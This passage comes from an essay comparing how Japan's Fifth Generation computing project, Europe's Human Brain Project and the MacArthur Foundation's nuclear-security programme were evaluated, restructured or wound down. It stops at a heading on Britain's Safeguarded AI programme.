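Computer manufacturers lent ICOT most of its researchers, usually young engineers who stayed for about three years. In 1991 ICOT had 90 people, and another 500 worked on the project in companies. Warren pointed out that ICOT could not choose most of its staff and lost them just as they became experienced, though its leaders stayed throughout. The arrangement also gave hundreds of engineers some research training, which they took back to their employers.

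### How ordinary processors caught up

ICOT and the manufacturers first built a workstation designed for logic programming. They then built an experimental parallel machine, the Multi-PSI, and finally five models of a parallel inference machine. The largest had 512 processors and reached 156 million inferences a second.

The ministry's evaluation committee reported in March 1993 that the project had far exceeded its speed target (Committee for Development and Promotion of Basic Computer Technology, *Final Evaluation Report*), but it was comparing the result with 100 million, the bottom of the original range. It also had to add up all five models to count more than 1,000 processors. Still, the machine was thousands of times faster than the systems of 1981, and Warren compared the feat to climbing Everest.

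The committee described the machine as about 100 times faster than a large general-purpose computer. But ordinary workstations used cheap processors that companies sold in large numbers and kept improving. Warren wrote in 1992 that these already equalled or beat ICOT's special workstations at running logic programs. He thought commercial parallel computers might also come close to ICOT's parallel machines if somebody moved the software to them.

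ICOT soon did so, and its own figures support Warren. The 512 processors in its largest machine had each made about 300,000 inferences a second. In November 1993, ICOT released a version of KL1 for ordinary computers, which made 3.7 million inferences a second on a single DEC machine (Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*). At that rate, 42 such processors would have equalled the larger machine's peak speed. The test programs may have differed, and processors usually lose some speed when many work together, but the gap is too large for these to explain.

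### Why the stages did not change the course

According to *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, the planners were to write the detailed plan for each stage at the end of the previous one, and the budget was to depend on what the researchers had achieved. The planners replaced Prolog and added programs for genetics and legal reasoning. From the middle stage, they also narrowed the work on speech and images because it needed far more background knowledge than they had assumed. But they kept logic programming and the special machines.

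Warren blamed the project's framework, which fixed the duration, phases, milestones and hardware in advance and was better suited to developing an industrial product. The main milestone, inferences per second, measured how quickly the machines ran logic programs, but a sceptic would have wanted to know whether an ordinary computer could solve the same problem more cheaply. Neither the ministry nor ICOT had agreed on a result that would end the hardware work.

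Evidence on the larger question arrived very late. Shunichi Uchida, a senior manager at ICOT, dated the first clear proof that the system could handle a large AI problem to late 1991, when a theorem-proving program sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors. The ministry began its final evaluation that November. The designers of the five parallel machines compared them systematically only after the main project had ended, too late for the results to save any money.

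### The evaluation of June 1992

On 3 June 1992, ICOT held a closed evaluation workshop at a Tokyo hotel. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) describes the foreign guests as scientists who had cooperated with and encouraged the project, and says ICOT wanted to thank them. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the research centre's director, chaired the workshop. Ten guests each had ten minutes to give an evaluation, and after a buffet supper a ministry official spoke about what would happen next.

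Ehud Shapiro of Israel's Weizmann Institute, one of the ten speakers, described the event as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two ministry officials attending. He wrote that members of the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another to praise the project and ask for more time (Shapiro (1992)). He was partly joking, and added that, as far as he knew, nobody had coordinated the talks, so the speakers might simply be right. He belonged to the same circle, because GHC had drawn on his own language, Concurrent Prolog.

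Wolfgang Bibel, a German computer scientist who had shared Fuchi's vision since 1979, judged the project in several ways and admitted that readers might consider him biased (Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*). An accountant would check the original targets, and Bibel thought ICOT had met the central ones. An economist would call the project a total failure so far, since its economic impact was "probably close to zero". Bibel preferred to ask how the world differed from one without the project, and by that standard he called it an outstanding success.

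That is a good question for a funder to ask, but Bibel answered only half of it. He listed the papers, machines, trained researchers and foreign programmes that followed, without considering what Japan's engineers would otherwise have done with 54 billion yen. He also believed that logic made writing software faster by orders of magnitude. The ministry's committee reported that programmers wrote one parallel circuit simulator in about three person-months, a tenth of the usual effort or less, but neither Bibel nor the committee describes a trial in which comparable teams wrote the same program in different languages.

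Evan Tick, an American who had worked at ICOT for a year, thought its best result was a generation of computer scientists (Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*). Engineers from rival companies had worked together, published abroad, earned doctorates and sometimes changed employers, which was unusual in Japan. He called these opinions unsubstantiated, but he had seen the changes firsthand. He also said critics could call the attempt to leapfrog commercial processors naive.

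Philip Treleaven of University College London advised governments on research programmes and had worked briefly at ICOT. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, he credited the project with pushing Japanese companies into software and persuading European governments to fund joint research by companies and universities. He gave no figures to separate the project's effect on Japanese companies from their general growth. He also defended the choice of logic on the grounds that neural networks, the obvious rival, were a good seven years away in 1982. That is a fair defence of the original decision, but by his dating neural networks arrived in about 1989, just as ICOT began its most expensive stage.

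ICOT could hardly have found many people who understood the work and had no stake in it. Keith Clark of Imperial College, another originator of the approach, declared a "vested interest" (Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*). Alain Michard, a French researcher, had never dealt directly with ICOT, but he worked in a different field and so concentrated on how to use the results (Michard (1992), in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*). Even the chairman of the ministry's committee, Hidehiko Tanaka of the University of Tokyo, had worked closely with ICOT on similar machines for ten years, according to Tick. Two decades earlier, Britain's Science Research Council had chosen a judge from outside the field, Lighthill, and that choice was just as likely to influence the answer.

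The friends' criticisms are therefore better evidence than their praise. Shapiro had hoped the project would prove logic programming superior beyond doubt, but he concluded that its applications had shown "the practicality of the approach, but not its conclusive superiority", partly because ICOT had developed them itself rather than leaving that to people who needed them. Most speakers thought the hardware mattered less than the software in the long run, and some called the investment in hardware a mistake. Nearly everyone agreed that ICOT should move its software to ordinary computers.

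### Closing down in stages

The ministry had already announced, two days earlier, that it would release the results, and its own committee also recommended moving the software to existing computers. In August 1992 ICOT put 77 programs on the internet, free for anyone to use. Many of them ran only on ICOT's special machines, so the ministry funded a follow-on project from April 1993 to March 1995, which Uchida described as a "soft-landing".

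| Fiscal year | Budget (billion yen) | Staff at ICOT | Staff at companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 7.2 | 90 | 500 |
| 1992 | 3.6 | 60 | 200 |
| 1993 | 1.3 | 40 | 50 |
| 1994 | 1.3 | 40 | 50 |

This was in effect a tie-off grant, costing about 5% as much as the main project. Its researchers wrote KLIC, which translated KL1 programs into C so that they could run on almost any computer. They moved the most promising applications to ordinary Unix machines, and ICOT gave its parallel machines to universities. Between 1991 and 1993, about 30 researchers from the project took posts at major universities, and others went back to their companies to work on parallel computing.

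By late 1994 people at 2,200 sites in 45 countries had downloaded 12,000 files, and dozens of universities were using KLIC for teaching. Downloads are weak evidence of use, though. The rescue was also incomplete. ICOT warned users that its large KL1 programs were hard to move to KLIC (ICOT's *NOTICES FOR IFS KL1 PROGRAM EXECUTION ON KLIC*), and some of the archived software no longer runs on any current machine.

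The research centre closed in March 1995, and ICOT ceased to exist that December. A small successor, the Research Institute for Advanced Information Technology, maintained the software. It also funded 22 of 27 proposed university projects to extend the software, and could withdraw support from those that made too little progress (AITEC, 1996). The grants lasted one or two years, and many went to former ICOT people. Nakamura and Shibuya nevertheless praised the Fifth Generation project for weaning its research off government money (*Japan's technology policy*, 1996). That praise was premature, at the least, because a body attached to a government-backed centre was still funding so much of the research.

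### Whether it should have turned earlier

Nakamura and Shibuya also argue that the project should not be blamed for its lack of commercial results, because the ministry wanted basic research that would benefit the whole world. Furukawa's account partly supports them. But the ministry's high-level committee evidently thought commercial use mattered, since it noted that companies could not turn the results into products within a few years. If the purpose was basic research, the project had even less reason to spend so much on machines that only ICOT could use.

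The best time to change course was probably 1989. The project's last four years cost nearly 25 billion yen, or 45% of the total. ICOT already had KL1 and the Multi-PSI, and the later machines were only about two and a half times faster per processor. It could have built one of them instead of five, started moving KL1 to commercial computers immediately, and given the applications to outside groups. Shapiro's proposal for doing this in 1992 would have cost 500 million yen a year for 50 research groups.

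Bibel replied that nobody could demonstrate the approach without completing the machines, and he admired the Japanese for keeping to their goals for so long. He had a point about scale. General-purpose parallel computers suitable for this work were only beginning to reach the market when the project ended, and without its own hardware ICOT could not have shown speed-ups of 200 times on 256 processors. That is a much better argument for building one large machine than for building five. But closing everything in 1989 would probably have been a false stop, because it would have scattered the researchers before they had tested KL1 on anything substantial.

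The project's people and ideas outlasted its machines. *Logic programming in the context of multiparadigm programming* places GHC and KL1 in the line of research that led to the programming language Oz. Work on concurrent logic programming continues, including *GLP* (2026), a new language of this kind designed for AI. This scientific legacy is respectable for a small field but modest for a project that meant to define the next generation of computers.

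Tick thought a permanent institute could give Japan's researchers the same benefits without the pressure to deliver advanced products by a deadline. But the ministry had already chosen another ten-year programme, Real World Computing, and a founding committee met to discuss it on 19 and 20 May 1992, two weeks before the evaluation workshop (Hwang 1992). Treleaven found the new plan strikingly similar to the old one, with neural networks in place of logic.

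## Europe's Human Brain Project

The European Commission funded the Human Brain Project from October 2013 to September 2023. Within two years of its start, the project had new leaders, a new organisation and a narrower purpose. It began as an attempt to simulate the human brain in a computer and ended as a supplier of shared tools for brain research. Japan's ministry, by contrast, kept its Fifth Generation project on the same basic course for more than a decade.

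### A promise in two versions

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), had been working with IBM since 2005 to simulate a column of about 100,000 neurons from a rat's brain. In July 2009 he told a conference in Oxford that he would simulate the human brain. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, according to *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019).

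A year later the European Commission invited proposals for ten-year technology "flagships" worth about €1 billion each. It picked six pilot projects, and 25 experts evaluated them (EPFL's *HBP Summit Showcases Successes of Year One*). In January 2013 it announced two winners, Markram's project and one on graphene. The criteria included scientific vision, benefit to society and the size of the scientific community behind each proposal. These criteria rewarded big promises and long lists of members. In *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (2014), the neuroscientists Frégnac and Laurent admit that they joined without believing everything the organisers promised, because they thought such an opportunity was unlikely to come again.

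The formal proposal was more careful than Markram's speech. It offered computing infrastructure for brain research, and only "ultimately" an attempt to reproduce the brain's computational abilities. But after the first year, EPFL, which coordinated the project, was still telling the public that the ultimate goal was a simulation on the scale of the human brain.

The billion euros was also less certain than it sounded. The Commission expected to pay about half. The rest depended on researchers winning grants from national agencies and then persuading the project's managers to accept them as partners. An executive committee of three scientists, led by Markram, held most of the power, and two of the three worked at EPFL. The graphene project put the leaders of all its subprojects on its executive board, and caused little controversy.

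### The revolt of 2014

In spring 2014, during a start-up phase for which the Commission was paying €54 million, the executive planned the larger second phase. The plan dropped research on non-human primates and gave experiments a much smaller role. It also removed cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as memory and perception, from the core programme, and the 18 scientists who led that work resigned.

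On 7 July neuroscientists published the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), which had more than 150 signatories at first and eventually more than 800. They wrote that many laboratories had refused to join the project from the start because its approach was too narrow, and they asked for a transparent review of its science and management. If the Commission could not provide one, they wanted the money to go to individual researchers through the European Research Council, which awards grants by competition. This would have ended the programme without reducing spending on neuroscience. They pledged that if the Commission did not adopt these recommendations, they would not apply for partner grants and would urge colleagues to do the same. The threat was serious because those grants were supposed to supply half the budget.

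Many of the signatories could have competed for the money, so they had an interest in the outcome, but they also had a strong scientific argument. Frégnac and Laurent explained that nobody had a detailed map of the connections between neurons to guide a large simulation, and that the project had stated no biological hypotheses for the simulation to test. Supporters replied that biologists had also attacked the Human Genome Project, which went on to succeed. Frégnac and Laurent answered that the genome project had a well-defined goal and faced mostly technical problems. Their answer is convincing about the simulation but less so about the databases and brain maps, which could be useful to many researchers without a unifying hypothesis.

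Markram later said the dispute had been about how to divide the money, and that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision". He was probably right about those neuroscientists, but a project that relied on outsiders for half its budget could not safely ignore their views.

Frégnac and Laurent proposed that the Commission either remove neuroscience from the project and rename it, split it into separate technology and neuroscience programmes, or repair it. The project attempted repair, which they thought would be the hardest option.

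### The reviewers and the mediators

The Commission's reviewers called for "important corrective actions" in March 2015. According to Science|Business' *Europe’s €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says* (2015), they found decent progress in some subprojects but little integration between them, and warned the leaders against creating unrealistic expectations. That September, the managers described the review to national funders as positive and said the project had met many of its goals (Human Brain Project (2015)).

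The project's board of directors had meanwhile set up a mediation committee of 27 scientists from inside and outside the project. Its chairman, Wolfgang Marquardt, ran the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, a partner in the project. Another member, Peter Dayan of University College London, had signed the open letter. *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (Theil, 2015) reports that all but two of the 27 agreed with the critics almost point by point. This is better evidence for the critics' case than the number of signatures, because the project commissioned the mediation and several of its members took part.

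On the science, the mediators found that the project had lost credibility by raising unrealistic expectations about understanding the brain and treating its diseases. They advised it to:

- set a few concrete goals that it could reach in the time available;
- bring back cognitive and systems neuroscience;
- build several models that worked at different scales and complemented one another;
- spend part of its budget on open competitions;
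- describe its mission honestly.

They also wanted the project to divide the simulation into smaller, better-defined computing problems, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015). Even the leading critics supported the project's work on software, data and mathematical models.

The mediators said that a few scientists, Markram above all, held too much power, and they asked for more openness towards the project's partners. They also warned that EU funding was falling while the scientific goals were widening, and that national agencies were reluctant to join (Research Professional News). Their advice to restore cognitive neuroscience widened the goals further, so following it meant cutting something else.

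Theil puts most of the blame on the Commission, which had chosen the project through closed panels and confidential reviews. American neuroscientists had similar doubts about their government's BRAIN Initiative in 2013. US officials put the initiative on hold while 15 experts spent a year defining it and holding public workshops, then let many teams compete for grants. Europe had the same argument after it had chosen a consortium and given its leaders control of the money.

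### What changed and what did not

The board voted to dissolve the executive on 26 February 2015, before the mediators' report became public. On 30 October the Commission signed a new agreement that guaranteed funding until at least 2019.

| What the mediators advised | What the project had done by the end of 2015 |
|---|---|
| Spread power more widely | Replaced the executive with a 22-member board and planned a new legal body that no single institution could control |
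| Restore cognitive neuroscience | Chose four new projects by competition |
| Open part of the budget | Opened €8.9 million, a tenth of the core budget for the next two years |
| Set fewer goals | Selected four subjects to start with: memory, sleep and waking, vision, and consciousness |
| Divide up the simulation | Gave no clear sign of rethinking it |

Existing groups also had to reapply for funding every two years. In Science|Business' *€1B Human Brain Project back on track after Commission signs new contract* (2015), Dayan said the project had adopted much of the advice on governance but only a "minor-to-modest" share of the advice on science. Alexandre Pouget of the University of Geneva worried that it might still spend enormous sums on a simulation that he said the mediators had found not credible. Marquardt would not say whether the project should have gone further, because he had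 been a mediator and not a reviewer.

This limited what mediation could achieve. Both sides could agree to share power, but it was much harder to settle by negotiation whether a simulation would work, and the project included the people whose jobs depended on it. A reviewer with the power to end the simulation work would have been better placed to decide.

Restoring cognitive neuroscience also did not bring back the people who had left. Some important scientists from the first phase waited to see what would happen (Scientific American's *Troubled Billion-Euro Brain Project Secures Another 3 Years' Funding*). Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist at Göttingen, left for good. The four winning projects were of very high quality, according to the final evaluation for the Commission, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024). But the sudden change of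 research groups made it harder to connect their work to the rest of the project. The project's leadership changed several more times between 2016 and 2020.

### What the money bought

The project received €607 million in total, of which the EU paid €406 million, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. The final evaluators mistakenly describe the whole sum as EU funding. The project's 2015 plan included another €100 million EU grant that would run until 2025, but funding stopped in September 2023.

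The main product is EBRAINS, an online platform that opened in 2019. It combines about 160 software tools with more than 1,000 datasets and access to supercomputers. Its best-known part is an atlas of the human brain, which maps more than 200 areas and allows for differences between individuals. Researchers can use it to look up what others have measured in a region or to build a model of that region. In September 2023 EBRAINS had 8,475 users at about 1,500 institutions. The evaluators warn that this figure does not separate out people who logged in only once, and they did not know how many users came from outside the project.

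The project also supported SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, two computing systems whose chips work like networks of neurons. Both existed before 2013, but the project paid for the software that let other researchers use them and helped develop their successors.

The project never simulated a human brain cell by cell. Its researchers produced a detailed computer map of one region involved in memory, with about 5 million neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in the whole brain. They had more success with much coarser models of the whole brain. One of these, The Virtual Brain, uses an equation to describe the combined activity of a large population of neurons, and takes the connections between populations from scans of a patient. In a trial with 356 patients, doctors at French hospitals have tested whether such models can improve epilepsy surgery by finding where a patient's seizures start. The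 trial had not reported results when the evaluators finished their work in July 2024. The evaluators also noted that these models could not yet represent thinking.

Pipa and colleagues were very positive overall. They credit the project with "a new paradigm of digital neuroscience" and more than 3,000 publications, and report that it exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for the use of EBRAINS. However, all five evaluators had taken part in earlier reviews of the project, and the three people they name as interviewees all worked on it. As with the friends who judged Japan's Fifth Generation project, their criticism is more persuasive than their praise. They found the work on brain-inspired AI fragmented, and said the project had not planned its robotics research as a whole. Hospitals made little use of its first platform for sharing patient data. Its early studies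 of human thinking produced no major breakthroughs, mainly because they did not take advantage of the project's other resources.

Scientists outside the evaluation saw the same weakness. Frégnac, who was still a member in 2023, said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Wolf had expected a conceptual breakthrough after ten years but did not find one.

### The leaders' defence

The project's leaders did not accept that they had failed. In the Human Brain Project's brochure *Pioneering digital neuroscience*, they quote a 2012 summary of the goal, which was to "lay the technical foundations" for a new kind of brain research. By that standard EBRAINS is a success. Katrin Amunts of Jülich, the scientific director from 2016, said after the final evaluation that the vision had been to change how neuroscientists work in the age of digital tools, and that outsiders now recognised this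 (EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*). She also said the project had been a learning process and that not everything could work from the start.

The quotation is fair, but the leaders leave out the other version of the promise, which Markram and EPFL gave to the public. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, doubted that it would have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, the promise of a simulation helped win funding for the infrastructure, and the leaders later asked people to judge only the infrastructure.

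A stronger defence comes from John Ngai, who directs the American BRAIN Initiative and had no obvious reason to favour a European rival. He said that the move to EBRAINS had produced a valuable tool, and that large projects may reasonably collect data when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain.

### Rescue or prolongation

When the revolt began, the Commission had paid for only the first phase, and about €350 million of EU money was still to come. Critics had complained about the management, the simulation and the decision to put so much of European brain research in one consortium. Restructuring is a good remedy for bad management, and it worked reasonably well here. It left the single consortium in place and was less effective against the simulation, which the project gradually replaced with more modest models without announcing that the original plan had failed.

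Restructuring probably rescued sound work. If the Commission had closed everything in 2015, the atlas would have lost its main source of support while its developers were putting it together, and the chip projects might never have opened their machines to outsiders. It is harder to show that this work needed one huge project. Before the flagship, the same EU programme had supported joint work by neuroscientists and computer engineers in projects of up to €12 million, and €350 million would have paid for about 29 projects of that size. Pipa and colleagues argue that smaller projects, which usually involve one or two main disciplines, could not have brought so many fields together. But they also found that many parts of the project were never integrated.

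Frégnac and Laurent's second option, separating the technology from the neuroscience, might therefore have been better. The Commission could have kept paying for shared tools and opened the rest of the budget to competition, instead of a tenth of it. Splitting the programme would also have been risky, because engineers can easily build the wrong tools without regular contact with the scientists who use them. From 2016 the project tried to prevent this by having both groups design tools together, which the evaluators considered one of its best decisions.

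Under the new arrangements, the Commission could stop funding the project every two years, when groups reapplied, but it had no clear rule for deciding whether to do so. It had said only that funding would depend on its budget, the quality of proposals and the project's performance. The project's goal had also changed, so success increasingly meant that people were using EBRAINS, and a failed simulation no longer counted against the project.

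The Commission was still undecided about EBRAINS as the project ended. In March 2023, six months before the main funding stopped, it rejected an application for €38 million to keep the platform running. It reopened the call in June after talks with the project, and in January 2024 it launched a €38 million core grant, equal to about 6% of the whole project's cost, to develop the platform's services until 2026.

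## The MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear security

At the end of 2020 the MacArthur Foundation, a private foundation in Chicago, decided to stop funding work on preventing nuclear war. It was the largest foundation supporting this small field of think tanks, university centres and campaign groups, and it withdrew from the field entirely. American specialists had far fewer other funders to turn to than European neuroscientists had when the Human Brain Project wound down, since the neuroscientists could still apply to national agencies and the European Research Council. AI played no part in MacArthur's decision, but the case is relevant to AI safety, which also aims to prevent a catastrophe and depends on a few large donors.

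### The Big Bet of 2015

MacArthur had funded work on international security since 1984. Some of its early grantees contributed to the American programme that helped secure the former Soviet arsenal. In 2014 Julia Stasch became the foundation's president and inherited 18 programmes. She closed many of them and concentrated the money on four "Big Bets", large, time-limited programmes meant to transform their fields, according to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*. The four covered nuclear weapons, climate change, criminal justice and Nigeria.

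The foundation's board endorsed the nuclear strategy in December 2015. The number of nuclear weapons had fallen from 70,000 at the height of the Cold War to nearly 16,000, but countries still held enough highly enriched uranium and plutonium to make tens of thousands more (MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*). MacArthur wanted governments to stop producing this material and get rid of what they had. Under its theory of change, the "nuclear regime", meaning the treaties, agreements and habits that restrain nuclear weapons, would be stable again by 2025, and governments would have negotiated a global agreement on the material by 2030.

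Between October 2014 and June 2020, MacArthur made 228 grants to 88 organisations, totalling $100.8 million. Grantees wrote policy proposals, arranged informal talks between experts from rival countries, and trained people to work in the field, but they could not make governments sign agreements. After Donald Trump's election in 2016, the foundation put more money into protecting existing treaties, but *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) found that the foundation had not significantly changed its methods or the results it expected. The foundation's leaders did not receive the theory of change, with a plan for evaluating it, until March 2019, more than three years after the board had endorsed the strategy.

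### What the evaluators found

Gienapp and her colleagues worked for ORS Impact, a Seattle consultancy that MacArthur had hired in 2017 to evaluate the strategy while it was under way. They did 146 interviews in the year to May 2020, according to the methods annex (MacArthur Foundation, 2021): 87 with grantees, 14 with people on a congressional fellowship that MacArthur supported, 21 with American and European officials, and 24 with outside experts. They also surveyed grantees, and a subcontractor analysed about 1.7 million items from the Twitter accounts of members and committees of Congress to see how much they discussed nuclear issues.

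About 70% of the interviews were with people who had a reason to keep MacArthur happy, and the evaluators acknowledged that these people might exaggerate their success. Grantees had suggested most of the officials interviewed. The criticism is therefore more credible than the praise, as in the final evaluation of the Human Brain Project.

The evaluators found that grantees had produced credible proposals, helped to keep rival governments talking, and contributed to some national decisions, including the closure of a plutonium fuel plant in South Carolina and American funding for research into submarine fuel that could not be used in weapons. But the United States had meanwhile withdrawn from three agreements, among them the Iran nuclear deal, and the regime was "considerably weaker" than when the strategy began. Talks on a treaty to end production of fissile material for weapons had stalled,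 and the evaluators doubted that grantees could restart them.

Gienapp and colleagues concluded that there was no clear "line of sight" from the grants to a stable regime by 2025, unless global conditions became more favourable and the foundation changed both its theory of change and its grants. They were unsure whether the cause was politics, gaps in the theory or their own data. They also identified remaining opportunities, such as disposing of material that the American and Russian armed forces had declared surplus.

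The MacArthur Foundation left the condition that began with "unless" out of its own summary. It did warn that the evaluators had not assessed the wider nuclear field or the grantees' work in general, and added, "Broader interpretation or application of findings is a misuse of this report."

### From one strategy to a whole field

MacArthur nevertheless left the whole field. The evaluation could justify ending the Big Bet or changing its goals, but the evaluators had not asked whether MacArthur should keep funding research groups, as it had for decades, or whether the money would do more good elsewhere. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* called it "puzzling" that the board had not moved the money to nuclear work with better prospects. The association was a grantee and wanted the money, but its objection was fair.

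The foundation gave several reasons for leaving. Big Bets were "time-limited by design", according to its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*, and a review had concluded that this one would miss its goals. *Impactful Grantees and Political Conditions*, by Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, the staff who ran the programme, argued that success depended on politics and that Joe Biden's election would probably not change enough in time. John Palfrey, who succeeded Stasch in 2019, gave Inside Philanthropy a more general reason: "if we don't end programs, we won't be able to change with the times".

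The time limit explains why the Big Bet had to end at some point, and the foundation has also been closing the other three. But MacArthur ended the nuclear programme earlier than planned, according to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). The time limit does not explain that, or why the foundation dropped the kind of support it had given for 30 years before the bet. Staff changes may have mattered too. The foundation had a new president, and the programme had just lost Emma Belcher, who had led it for nearly a decade and left in 2020 to run the Ploughshares Fund, a smaller nuclear funder.

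Palfrey's reason is the strongest of these, since a foundation that never ends programmes cannot start new ones. But that means choosing between causes, and an evaluation of one strategy cannot show which to choose. MacArthur announced the exit together with the missed goals, which made it easy for other donors to conclude that nuclear work was hopeless, much as readers of the ALPAC report had concluded that machine translation was impossible.

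The goals were also questionable. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, pointed out that experts and policymakers had been trying to end production of weapons-usable material since the 1960s, and thought it could be unrealistic to expect a breakthrough in five to ten years. A funder with a goal like that will probably find itself off course at the midpoint review even if its grantees are doing well.

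### Three years and $30 million

MacArthur emailed its grantees in February 2021 and held calls with them over the following weeks. It then committed $30 million to a "capstone", a last round of grants. Staff made the final grant decisions in June 2022, the last payments were due at the end of 2023, and the projects were to finish by mid-2024 (Kalionzes and Schlater). Few of the exits in this history gave grantees as much time or money.

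Even so, the news came as a surprise. John Tierney, a former congressman who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, said he had not expected it and doubted that anyone he knew in the field had. Grantees knew that the Big Bet had a time limit, but MacArthur had supported many of them for much longer, and they may have assumed that its support would continue in another form. One of the main lessons the foundation's staff later drew was to plan the end from the start and talk about it unambiguously.

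For the closing evaluation, ORS Impact interviewed 68 people over 20 months and graded progress on each aim as none, "some", "mixed" or "good".

| Aim | Grants | Grantees | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring new people and organisations into the field | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed progress |
| Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3 million | 5 | Some progress |
| Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power to protect the climate | $3.1 million | 5 | Some progress |
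| Support the field's core organisations | $12.8 million | 10 | Good progress |

Another $4 million or so went to work outside these aims.

The one "good" grade seems too high. MacArthur had hoped the core organisations would find long-term funding to replace its own. All ten had tried to raise funds, but fewer than half had found any replacement, and most worried whether they could carry on as before. The researchers studying deterrence had only about two years and were still working when the evaluation ended.

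The aim of bringing new people into the field conflicted with the exit. Many grantees created openings for young people and people of colour, and some of those who took them found jobs in the field. But a few grantees noticed that recently arrived women and people of colour were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. Staff hoped a more diverse field would be better at raising money. That may prove true in the long run, but giving the core organisations a larger share of the funding would probably have kept more people employed in the meantime.

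Flexible money helped some grantees. One used a multi-year general grant to win matching funds from an individual donor, and another proposed to put its final award into an endowment that would permanently fund a nuclear policy fellowship (Chang and colleagues).

### Did the exit halve the field's funding?

Estimates of the loss differ widely. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, wrote in 2022 that MacArthur had recently provided roughly half of all philanthropic funding for nuclear security. But Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, expected a gap of only about $5 million a year after 2023. Alexandra Toma ran the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of donors, and used its data. These are the figures behind the estimates:

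| Estimate | From MacArthur | Whole field | MacArthur's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants in 2018, cited by Longview | About $28 million | $51.9 million | 54% |
| ORS Impact, cited by Longview | About $36 million | $81 million | 45% |
| Toma's yearly averages | $15 million | $47 million | 32% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. Foundations often award several years of money at once, so figures for a single year such as 2018 can be misleading. The ORS Impact figure probably covers about two years, because MacArthur's total of $100.8 million averages around $17.5 million a year. By that measure, Toma's average for MacArthur is slightly low.

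The rest of the difference arises because the estimates measure different things. Longview reported MacArthur's share of the money before the exit. Toma subtracted the $10 million a year that she expected Longview to give, which left $5 million. But Longview had not promised that sum. It had no fixed budget, and said it expected to be able to fund $10 million of grants if its staff found enough good ones. The field seems to have lost a little over a third of its foundation money, and how much it got back seems to have depended mostly on Longview, a newcomer.

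Toma herself thought the totals were misleading, because several organisations had few other large donors and a new funder would not necessarily support the same ones. Longview's first grant, for example, was $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, mainly for policies to stop a conflict between major powers from becoming a nuclear war. Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Nobody seems to have counted how many specialists left or how many organisations closed, so it is unclear whether she was right.

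### What the grantees said

The Arms Control Association received $400,000 a year from MacArthur, a quarter of its $1.6 million budget. Tierney wrote to his centre's supporters with "considerable urgency" about MacArthur's "abandonment of the field". Both organisations were asking supporters for help at the time, so they had a reason to stress the damage. Tierney later told Inside Philanthropy that the centre was "very stable" and would adjust.

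Rachel Bronson, who ran the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said the exit "is proving disruptive", though she was grateful for three years' notice. In the closing evaluation, a couple of the core organisations said that they or the field were in crisis, a couple were confident, and most were anxious but hopeful. Belcher, whose own fund was trying to fill some of the gap, called the exit a setback but thought it mainly showed how few donors the field had.

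A Pacific Forum article written after a July 2025 workshop described a wider decline in the universities, think tanks and government offices that work on nuclear policy, and fewer openings for new specialists. MacArthur's exit cannot have caused all of this, since the foundation did not fund government offices.

### The war in Ukraine and the new donors

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a year after MacArthur told its grantees about the exit and four months before it made its last grant decisions. The foundation said that the war had raised the threat of a nuclear detonation to levels not seen since the Cold War (MacArthur Foundation's *Statement on Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine*), but it kept to its exit timetable.

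The war made a global agreement on nuclear material even less likely, which supported the decision to end the Big Bet. But it also made other work more urgent, such as keeping rival governments in contact during a crisis, which the evaluators had counted among the grantees' successes. A funder that aimed to reduce nuclear risk had good reason to reconsider leaving the field. MacArthur would have needed new money to stay, because it had already planned how to spend the $30 million.

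The exit did attract some new donors. Longview said that MacArthur's departure had prompted it to consider the field, and it hired Carl Robichaud from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, which had funded nuclear work since the 1980s. The Patient Philanthropy Fund, which Founders Pledge set up partly for moments like this, also looked into the gap. It concluded that the grant it was considering, $1,500 to $2,000, would be mostly symbolic for an organisation working on nuclear risk, though it did help pay for Toma's report.

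Carnegie became the largest private donor in the field. In April 2025 it launched a consortium with Longview, Founders Pledge, the peace organisation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor (Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025)). The consortium started with a joint fund of up to $10.2 million, less than MacArthur used to give in an average year. Nearly 500 applicants answered the first call, and in January 2026 the consortium awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects. Carnegie separately awarded $8.2 million to 20 organisations that month. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish donor, has since joined the consortium, which expected to announce a second round of grants in late 2026.

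The consortium funds specific projects through competitions, whereas much of MacArthur's final money was general support that organisations could spend on salaries and rent. An organisation that lost $400,000 a year in general support may therefore win a project grant of the same size and still struggle to keep its staff.

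## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

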